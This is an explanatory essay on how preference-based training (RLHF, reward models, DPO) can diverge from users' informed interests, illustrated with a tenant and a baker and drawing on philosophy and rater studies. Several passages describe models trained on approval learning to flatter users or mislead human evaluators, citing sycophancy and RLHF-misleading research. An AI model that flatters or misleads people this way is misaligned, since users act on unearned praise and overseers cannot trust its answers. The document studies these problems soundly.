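# Rater approval and the user's informed interest in preference-based training

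## How ratings of answers become a training target

Preference-based training is the stage of building a chat assistant in which a developer adjusts a language model to suit people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a person reads a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine-learning research.

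Each choice records rater approval, which is what a reader thought of an answer on reading it, with the information and time available then. The user who wrote the request is also affected afterward, because they will believe the answer or act on it and live with the result. The user's informed interest is what they would want from the answer if they knew the relevant facts, including how acting on it would turn out. Rater approval and informed interest often coincide, since a clear and correct answer tends to win approval and help the user.

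Rater approval and the user's informed interest can also diverge. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord often keeps deposits, and asks whether to skip the last month's rent and let the deposit cover it. Answer A says that many tenants do this and supplies a short, firm letter to the landlord. Answer B says that many leases forbid it, asks what this lease says, and warns that the tenant could end up in arrears. The rater, usually a hired worker judging requests that other people wrote, has to pick one without having seen the lease. The tenant will learn which answer was better some weeks later, after the rater's choice has already gone into the training data.

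### The InstructGPT recipe

Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and later to improve machine-written summaries. OpenAI extended the approach to general requests with InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the InstructGPT training method, which most later work follows.

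Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests. This gave them a starting policy. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, which makes some answers to a given request likely and others rare.

Next, for each of some 33,000 requests, the researchers sampled several answers from their models and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yielded many preference labels, each recording that the contractor ranked one answer above another. Lambert explains that researchers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to take a request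 and an answer and output a single number, fitted so that the answers people preferred would tend to get higher numbers.

In the last step, the policy wrote answers to about 31,000 further requests that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. Using the reward model in place of raters makes the method affordable, because the model can score millions of answers without anyone reading them. Ouyang and colleagues ended each round of this training after one request, one answer and one score, so nothing that happens to the user afterwards can change the score.

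Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. Lambert stresses that labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, since writing style varies between models.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, they judged that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on approval can therefore serve users well, and any account of its failures should acknowledge this.

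### From choices to a number

To turn choices into scores, Ouyang and colleagues, like most developers since, relied on the Bradley-Terry model. It treats answers roughly as a rating system treats chess players. Each answer has a strength, its reward r, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

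The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. It equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Take the tenant's two answers and suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose A. The fit is best when the formula yields 0.7, and solving for the difference gives

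r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

A 90 to 10 split would have given 2.2, and an even split would have given 0. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a split like 70 to 30 is not unusual.

The figure of 0.85 depends only on the count. Some of the 70 may have known tenancy law and judged A correct for the place they had in mind. Others may have liked its brevity, its confidence, or the free letter. The fitted gap would be the same if all 70 had chosen A for its tone. It would also be the same if the 70 had thought A slightly nicer while the 30 had thought it ruinous, because a bare choice doesn't record how much was at stake. Some interfaces do ask for strength of preference. Lambert describes an early one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where raters used an eight-point scale but the developers still reduced each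 rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

The rewards also have no zero point. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a request changes none of the predicted choices. A high reward therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives people compared it with. Similarly, Lambert points out that the answer labeled as chosen is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

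*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model was made for matching players in games, and that it is not obvious why it should convert comparisons of text into usable scores. A chess player meets many opponents, but a given answer typically appears in only a few comparisons, and nobody polls 100 raters about the tenant's letter. The reward model has to combine evidence from loosely similar pairs and extrapolate from features of the text. If confident answers beat cautious ones across thousands of unrelated requests, a confident answer to the tenant may score well even though no rater ever saw the question.

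### Pushing the policy towards high scores

A policy trained on the reward alone would drift towards whatever text scored highest, including strange text unlike anything the raters had read. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave.

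Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole objective compactly. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

Here β sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A large β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. (Many texts put the coefficient directly on the penalty, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to its start.) In the exact solution, which PPO and similar algorithms only approximate, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward).

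If the starting policy gives the tenant answer A half the time and answer B half the time, training with the fitted gap of 0.85 and β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by e^0.85, or about 7/3. The trained policy then gives A 70% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. At β = 2, it would give A 84% of the time, a larger share than the raters who preferred A.

Developers can also apply a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. N takes the place of β. If the policy is equally likely to write A or B and the reward model scores A higher, then with N = 4 the user gets B only when all four answers are B, which is one time in 16. The selection uses only the order of the scores, so in this simple case a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as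 a gap of 0.85.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. In a review of training methods, *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes DPO as replacing the reinforcement-learning step with a supervised objective computed directly on the preferences. DPO uses the same labels, so it still trains the policy towards whatever the raters favoured.

### Who supplies the judgments

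Besides the user and the rater, two other parties shape the target. The author of the guidelines tells raters what should count as better, and the developer chooses which requests to send to raters, how hard to train and what to release. At OpenAI in 2022 these two roles overlapped, since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases with the contractors in a shared chat room. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's API customers, who determined the questions but did not rate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists the contractors, the researchers and the customers as the people whose preferences shape the model, and states that it does not claim they are the right ones. It describes what the model learned as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

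Since then, developers have replaced some of the raters' work with other ways of judging answers. In mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically by comparing it with a known result or running the code against tests. Lambert adds instructions that a script can check, such as requiring every sentence of a poem to begin with the letter g. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a checker rewards wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a consistent bias in a reward learned from human feedback reflects the preferences of the people who gave it.

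For requests with no checkable answer, the common substitute for a human rater is an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, usually following a written rubric. Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, is an established example. The judge's choices enter training in the same form as a person's, but the two may differ. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and LLM labels as draws from different distributions, and reports that correcting for the judge's bias gives better results than mixing the labels.

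*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and that DPO and Constitutional AI are also in use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, reports that developers now often add synthetic training data generated from written specifications of model behavior, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Lambert says that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that a smaller contract for such data costs around $500,000. Newcomers often avoid this expense by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Some products also ask their users which of two answers is better, though these choices may be used only to evaluate models, not to train them.

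Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* likewise finds little transparency about the process. Human approval presumably matters most for advice, explanation and tone, which machines are least able to check, and the tenant's question falls into this category.

### True, human and learned reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use separate symbols for three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is what the developer truly wants from an answer, such as correctness. R^human is the human rating an answer gets in practice, usually from one person under time pressure. R^train is the score that training maximises, typically the output of a reward model fitted to human choices.

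In one of their experiments, the task was to write a program that solves a stated problem. R* was whether the program passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average. R^human was the verdict of a student with programming experience who had ten minutes to inspect the program and could run tests of their own. The researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they observed how the students worked. The students mostly tried a couple of easy cases, so the researchers defined R^train as whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This crude stand-in correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49) and nearly as strongly as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

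The gap between R^train and R^human is an engineering problem. If a reward model gives a high score to garbled text that any rater would reject, a developer who shows the text to raters will find the fault and can collect labels to correct it. The same method does not close the gap between R^human and R*. If raters approve of a wrong answer, a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will score it highly, and showing the answer to more raters of the same kind, under the same conditions, will confirm the score.

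Wen and colleagues could measure the second distance because their tasks came with an answer key. The tenant's question has no answer key, so R* would have to be the tenant's informed interest, which depends on a lease the rater has not read and a landlord they have never met.

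## What approval, preference and informed interest each mean

If a user's informed interest is to serve as the standard when there is no answer key, it needs a definition that separates it from the other things a user can want. Suppose a baker plans to leave a salaried job and open a cake shop. The rent would be $3,000 a month. She expects to sell 50 cakes a month at $60 each, and the ingredients for each cake cost $20, so she would have $2,000 a month towards the rent. That is $1,000 short, before she pays herself anything. She would need to sell 75 cakes a month just to cover the rent. She pastes the plan into a chat assistant, asks it to tidy the wording, and mentions that she is signing the lease on Friday. She hopes to read that the plan is good.

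"What she wants from the answer" could mean any of five things:

| Notion | Meaning | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | What the words of her message ask for | Cleaner prose, with the figures left alone |
| Satisfaction on reading | How pleased she is when she finishes the answer | Praise for the plan and a few light edits |
| Stated preference | What she would say if someone asked what kind of answer she wants | Frank comments on the marketing, because she regards the finances as settled |
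| Informed preference | What she would want if she knew the relevant facts | The edits, plus a clear warning that the shop loses $1,000 a month at the sales she expects |
| Welfare | What is good for her, whether or not she would want it | Depends on what makes a life go well; perhaps an attempt to talk her out of the shop |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, works through a similar list of possible targets for AI systems. One is following instructions to the letter, which has the same problem as King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, which was granted literally. Similarly, an assistant that only corrects the baker's grammar does what she asked but helps her towards a lease she cannot afford.

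The baker's satisfaction as she reads depends on what she believes at the time. The philosopher R. M. Hare argues in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that frustrating a person's desire goes against their interest even if they never find out. The baker wants a shop that survives, and unearned praise works against that desire even if she later blames the economy for the shop's failure and remembers the assistant fondly.

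Asking the baker directly would help only partly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those a person has scaled down to fit poor circumstances. The baker's preference is misinformed. She sincerely says that the finances need no comment, because she has not noticed the shortfall.

Rater approval differs from all five because it belongs to someone other than the user. A rater who compares two answers to the baker has no stake in her shop. The rater may enjoy the praise less than she would, and may also never do the multiplication. When a product asks its own users to choose between two answers, their choices come closer to recording how satisfied they were when they read them.

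### What a better-informed person would want

Philosophers and economists developed the idea of an informed preference mostly as an account of what is good for a person. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion.

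Harsanyi wanted to explain, without appealing to anyone else's idea of the good, how people can want things that are bad for them. The principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for them. On this view, calling the lease a mistake means claiming that it conflicts with something the baker herself wants more.

A later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives a medical example. A man with pneumonia asks for medicine B, wrongly believing it works better than medicine A. B is his actual preference, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi admits that an informed preference is a theoretical construct that nobody can observe. Even an informed person cannot know the future, so Harsanyi settles for a list of likely scenarios with a reasonable probability for each.

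A user who knows the odds may prefer a different answer from one who knows the outcome. Suppose that nine in ten shops with the baker's figures would close, but hers survives because a hotel unexpectedly orders 100 cakes a month. She was right to want the warning given the odds, though she might have preferred the encouragement had she known the outcome. Among many users with similar plans, roughly the expected share will be lucky, so judging a policy by all their outcomes comes close to judging it by the odds.

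The idea is also hard to apply to answers, because a fully informed baker already knows about the shortfall and has no use for a warning. Railton (2003) offers a solution in an essay first published in 1986 and collected in *Facts, Values, and Norms*. He imagines A+, a version of person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation and no defects of reasoning. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's actual circumstances.

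Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of him, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. In the same way, the informed baker would want her actual self to see the figure of $1,000 before Friday. She would also know how much the news would hurt and could consider that when choosing the answer's wording.

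Other versions use different tests for which desires count. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it survives criticism by the relevant facts and logic, including a process of vivid reflection he named cognitive psychotherapy. James Griffin counted desires that a person forms by appreciating what the desired thing is like, and held that a life can be better with bitter truth than with comfortable delusion.

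How far informed preference differs from welfare depends on one's theory of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* sorts these theories into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective-list theories, which name certain goods as valuable for anyone. A desire theorist such as Harsanyi holds that the baker's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. A hedonist would ask how much pleasure and pain the shop would bring her. John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass tests the desire theories. The man makes no mistake of fact or logic, yet few people would think that success at counting improves his life. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, defining "informed" more strictly to exclude him makes welfare depend less on whether a person desires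 something and more on what that thing is.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, responds to an objection from David Enoch. People change a watch's battery because the time is a fact independent of the watch, and the watch may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch asks why, if a person's desires make things good for them, those desires should be corrected first. Sobel replies that information shows the person what an option would really be like, much as clearing the palate between ice creams helps a taster taste each one properly. The dispute makes little difference to judging answers, because the shortfall matters to the baker whether her informed preference makes the lease a bad idea or only reveals that it is one.

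A more damaging objection denies that the idea of the informed person makes sense. Norlin (1995), in a review, sets out two arguments for this by Connie Rosati. The first is that the adviser, meaning the informed version of the person, may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks in order to understand every option. Someone without empathy who bluntly lists their friends' faults may have no reason to care what a highly empathetic version of themselves would advise. The second is that appreciating very different lives takes different kinds of people, so an adviser who could appreciate them all might have no settled personality on which to base a choice.

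Sobel (1994) reaches a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calling the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum summary of Sobel's argument, distinguishes an adviser who lives the possible lives in turn and remembers them from one who forgets each life before starting the next. Memories of earlier lives would change how later ones felt. Forgetting avoids this, but may leave the adviser with conflicting verdicts and no agreed way to combine them.

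Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require people to know everything. An account based on what people would want if they knew as much as they were capable of knowing might avoid them. That standard is enough for most requests to an assistant, since someone like the baker can understand a rent figure without becoming a different person. Rosati's and Sobel's arguments are stronger when a user asks whether to have a child or join a monastery. An honest assistant may then have to say that no amount of information settles the choice.

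Murphy (1999) argues in *Simple desire fulfillment* that a theory of actual desires can already deal with desires based on false beliefs, without the hypothetical person. The baker's case suggests how this might work. She already wants to keep her savings and run a shop that lasts, and the warning serves both desires.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preference as a partial solution. It works when a user's wants change because they learn something. It doesn't work when people drift, deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones and it gives no way to choose between them. An assistant that serves only the user's current preferences might also change them for the worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead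 have the assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. For the baker, their standard and her informed interest lead to much the same answer.

### Three harder cases

A patient might ask an assistant to explain a scan report but not want to know how long people with the condition usually live. Railton's version of informed interest does not override this wish, because the informed patient can want the actual patient not to know. A cruder version would override it, on the ground that more information is always better. Harsanyi similarly accepts each dying patient's considered judgment as settling what is best for that patient. Most would presumably choose to keep taking strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in order to think clearly. The scan case is harder when the prognosis bears on a decision, such as whether to accept a gruelling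 treatment. Even then, the assistant could tell the patient that the decision depends partly on the prognosis and let them choose whether to hear it.

A student pastes in a problem on compound interest and asks for the answer without the lesson. If an exam next week tests the method, the student might, on reflection, want the working. If the sum is for a household budget, the answer may be all they need, and the message could be identical in both cases. Some students know exactly what they will miss but still want only the answer because a night shift starts in an hour, and full information would not change that preference. A student who was made to work through the problem might later come to love mathematics and be grateful, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about changing values implies that this later enthusiasm does not show the earlier preference was a mistake. A tutoring service could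 still insist on the lesson, because users expect different things of a tutor and a general assistant.

The third person is an experienced climber who plans a solo winter route, understands the danger and asks what to pack. Judged by informed preference, the best answer is a good packing list plus any facts the climber may have missed, such as a new avalanche warning. On some theories of welfare, the best answer would try to stop them. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can have full information, reason soundly about means and still pursue any end, including self-harm. He concludes that an assistant may need further limits on what it does. Harsanyi is more permissive, even about addiction. If an addict has carefully considered the facts and decided that keeping the habit is better, he counts that as the addict's informed preference. Readers who find this unacceptable are appealing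 to welfare or morality, and it would be clearer to say so than to call the addict uninformed.

### The charge of paternalism

Nobody can consult the informed baker, so a developer, a rater following guidelines or, in effect, the model has to judge what she would want. Each may mistake what they would choose in her place for what she would want, and then override her stated wishes while claiming to act on her deeper ones. Railton's own theory strengthens this worry because it leads him to expect that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do. Developers and raters know far less than the baker about her savings, her appetite for risk and how much she hates her present job.

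The best reply is that informing someone is different from deciding for them. The baker can read that the shop would lose $1,000 a month and sign the lease anyway, perhaps because she would rather try and fail than never try. If the assistant praises the plan and leaves out the shortfall, she chooses without a fact she would have used. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make the most informed choice possible and stays agnostic about which option is best. Rejecting informed interest would also fail to return control to the user as long as the training labels came from other people, because their approval would still determine which answers the policy learned to give.

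The reply justifies telling the baker about the shortfall once, clearly, and then tidying her prose, but not refusing to edit the plan or repeating the warning in every message. It does not remove all influence, because whoever selects the facts and decides how to present them can steer the choice. It also does not justify volunteering a prognosis to the patient who has declined one, because supplying that information would itself be the intrusion.

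### The central argument

The case for expecting preference-based training to depart from users' informed interests rests on five premises:

1. A reward model predicts the choices of the raters whose labels it learned from.
2. Those choices follow what raters know and value when they rate.
3. On some requests, they differ from what an informed user would choose.
4. The difference is systematic, leaning the same way across many raters and requests.
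5. Training exploits the difference by making the answers that benefit from it more common.

If all five hold, training will lead the policy to give more answers that raters approve of and informed users would reject.

One objection to the first premise is that no reward model predicts any particular rater well, because it learns from many people at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. The result may match nobody's opinion. The model also makes prediction errors, which could do more harm than the raters' own mistakes. But correcting those errors only brings the scores closer to the raters' collective choices, including those an informed user would reject.

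The second premise seems to assume that raters report their personal likes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments about whether an answer meets a standard, such as how well it follows instructions. A rater who enjoys flattery can still mark it down if the standard is accuracy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also adopts this reading and adds that the labels stay fixed while users and the world keep changing. The objection changes what "value" means in the premise, since a good standard can replace the rater's own taste, but it does not give raters knowledge they lack. Even a conscientious rater with a perfect definition of helpfulness would lack information needed to judge an answer to the tenant's question, because they have not read the lease.

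Approval and interest usually coincide, which is the main difficulty for the third premise. When someone asks for a recipe for six people or a shorter version of an email, a rater can see most of what matters. A rater may even judge better than the user. The baker is excited and her rater is not, so the rater may be the one who notices that 50 cakes do not pay the rent. The premise therefore has to be limited to some requests, and how many is an empirical question that depends largely on what raters cannot see. The problem would not be small even if approval and interest differed on only five requests in 100, because those five might include the leases and the scan reports.

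Random mistakes do little damage, even when they are frequent. Suppose that each of 101 raters independently has a 70% chance of preferring the answer that warns the baker. A majority will prefer it more than 99.9% of the time, although nearly a third of individual choices are wrong. The Bradley-Terry model allows only for errors of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err in consistent directions because the framing of a choice sways them, they fear losses disproportionately, and they misjudge small and large probabilities.

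Consistent errors do not average out. If most raters skip the arithmetic and each has only a 40% chance of preferring the warning, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 2% of the time, and adding raters makes the wrong result more likely. The objector can still answer that biases differ between people, so some raters' taste for praise offsets others' taste for severity. The labels alone cannot settle this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same choices can fit several combinations of preferences and errors, including the absurd one in which people act to frustrate their own preferences. Testing the fourth premise therefore requires a standard other than the labels, such as answers or beliefs already known to be wrong.

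The fifth premise could fail even if raters shared a strong bias. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces, because it multiplies their probabilities and cannot raise a probability of zero. The KL penalty also limits the change, and a developer who notices the model praising hopeless business plans can stop training and collect new labels. These protections are weakest when the bad answer is ordinary and hard to spot. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of unearned encouragement, so the starting policy will sometimes praise a plan like the baker's. A developer who reads that praise may like it for the same reasons the raters did.

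## Hired raters and the people who asked

A hired rater has to infer from the request why the user asked, whereas someone judging an answer to their own question already knows. Preference datasets differ in how directly the judge knows the need behind the question, and four well-known datasets cover most of that range.

### Four ways to collect a label

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to its customers' requests, recruiting them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

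*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also describes a second group of contractors, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the 40 people in that group. It remains unknown whether the customers would have made the same choices, because the second group were also outsiders judging other people's requests.

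*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three other arrangements. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

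| Labels | Who holds the need | Who bears the consequences | Who pays the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's customer | Customers who use the trained model | OpenAI |
| HH-RLHF | A user whose part the worker plays | Later users of models trained on the labels | Anthropic |
| Chatbot Arena | The visitor, unless they are only testing the models | The visitor, if they act on the answer | Nobody; the visitor gets free answers |
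| Community Alignment | Mainly the researchers, who want to learn how values differ | Later users of models trained on the labels | The makers of the dataset |

Only Chatbot Arena routinely has the person with the need judge the responses, and even there the need may be slight. A visitor comparing models may type in a riddle they already know the answer to. A crowdworker playing a tenant can imagine a lease but has no deposit at risk. Payment affects whose standard the judge applies, since a contractor who ignores the guidelines may lose the work, whereas an unpaid visitor can vote for any reason.

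Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers varies in strength across the last three datasets, and they suggest that this is partly because the judges had different roles. But the datasets also contain different requests and answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the role. To isolate it, researchers need to have judges in different roles rate the same requests and answers.

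### Strangers and authors reading the same text

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared how people label the emotions in their own posts with how others label them. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload recent posts, a total of 729, and mark every emotion each post expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled screenshots of the same posts.

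The researchers took the author's labels as correct and scored the strangers and the models against them with F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that were right with the share of the author's labels that the judge found. F1 runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Averaged over the emotions, the majority vote scored 0.32 for the demographically similar strangers, 0.28 for the dissimilar strangers, and 0.40 for the models.

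On the median post, none of the author's labels were among those that most of the dissimilar strangers agreed on. This may be partly because three people choosing from 28 labels often don't agree on any. When Li and colleagues scored the strangers individually, similar ones averaged 0.30 and dissimilar ones 0.28. Matching raters to users by age, gender and race would therefore improve the labels only a little. Telling the models the author's demographic details also made almost no practical difference.

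The models had no information that the strangers rating the posts lacked, so the models' higher score means the strangers missed clues in the posts. The strangers worked fast, earning $2 for a batch of five to ten posts that took eight to ten minutes. But the models also missed half of the emotions that authors reported, some of which probably couldn't be inferred from the posts. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked it as love, excitement and optimism. Strangers did best when the author named the feeling outright, with words like "happy" or "thank you".

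This result bears on requests where the right answer depends on the user's state of mind. A rater who cannot tell whether a message expresses grief or irritation will have trouble choosing between a consoling answer and a brisk one. The result does not measure how well outsiders judge helpfulness in general. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from 28 labels, and people who write to an assistant usually say what they want, while people posting about a dove have no reason to. People who write posts are also the best available authority on their own feelings, although Li and colleagues suspected that some had labelled their posts carelessly. Users have no such authority on whether a medicine is safe or a business plan is sound.

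### Requesters and outsiders judging the same results

Few researchers have asked requesters and outsiders to judge the same answers. The most direct test concerns web search and is more than a decade old. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had earlier typed into Google for their own reasons. For a sample of these queries, they showed two lists of ten results to the query's owner and to five other assessors. Everyone picked the list they would prefer if they had issued the query, and the screen did not show owners which queries were theirs.

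In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse, for example by moving lower-ranked results up, so they knew which list was better, at least on average, without relying on anyone's approval. Raters scored 1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. Owners had higher average scores than outsiders in all five experiments, by between 0.003 and 0.049, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A difference of 0.049 means that the percentage of right choices minus the percentage of wrong ones was about five points higher for owners.

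That gap is small, and the outsiders also preferred the better list on average. But the gap still affects how many judgments a company has to buy. In one experiment, the worse list came from deleting the third word of a long query, such as "Mastercard" from "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty". Detecting the difference took 24 owners or 43 outsiders. In another experiment, it took 60 of either group.

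A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outside assessors had disliked the change, but data from live searches and the owners' ratings were both close to neutral. Chouldechova and Mease could not describe the change, and they admit that readers have little reason to be convinced. They also cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, in which search systems ranked in much the same order whether the judgments came from the people who wrote the search topics or from others. Outsiders may therefore be good enough for ranking whole systems even when they misjudge particular requests.

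For chat assistants, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to such a test, although its outside judges were all machines. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. A model had written one answer with access to facts about the person and the other without them. An LLM judge (GPT-5.2) that could read these facts still had trouble predicting whether people wanted the answer to mention them. When people had a strong preference, the judge predicted their choice 58% of the time, while always guessing the answer without personal facts would have been right 55% of the time. The judge picked the personalised answer in 67% of all comparisons, while the people picked it in 45%.

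A reward model trained on some participants' choices did much better, predicting other participants' choices 73% of the time. The requesters' labels therefore contained information about other requesters' preferences that the general-purpose judge lacked. The researchers had picked pairs in which the personal facts made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

The requesters were not fully consistent either. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time. The number of headings and the length of the answer were the strongest predictors of what participants chose. A requester knows the situation but is still reacting to an answer they have just read.

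### Pay, time and the habit of agreeing

An outsider can make up for some missing knowledge by checking facts and thinking about the user's position, if the job allows it. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contract workers who assessed answers for Google. According to the passage that OSnews quotes, they judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* puts the lowest pay in the same Bloomberg report at $14 an hour, or 70 cents for a three-minute judgment.

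In three minutes, a rater can notice that an answer is rude or ignores half the question, but can rarely look up the rules on deposits in the tenant's state and compare both answers with them. A rater who cannot check will tend to judge by visible qualities such as fluency, structure and confidence, and other raters with the same deadline will probably do the same.

Google disputes how much these ratings matter. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, a spokesperson said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, rushed judgments would distort Google's evaluations more than its training. For developers who train on such labels, rushed judgments would distort training more directly.

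Advertised pay has risen since then. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs calculated a median of $50 an hour from 3,262 advertised rates. That figure covers all kinds of AI training work, including specialist coding and mathematics, and workers may not earn the advertised rate for every hour they work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees.

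Better-paid work can still be rushed and insecure. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who found work through the data company Mercor. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was cancelled. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. Her task was to score real users' conversations with a chatbot on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would vanish too.

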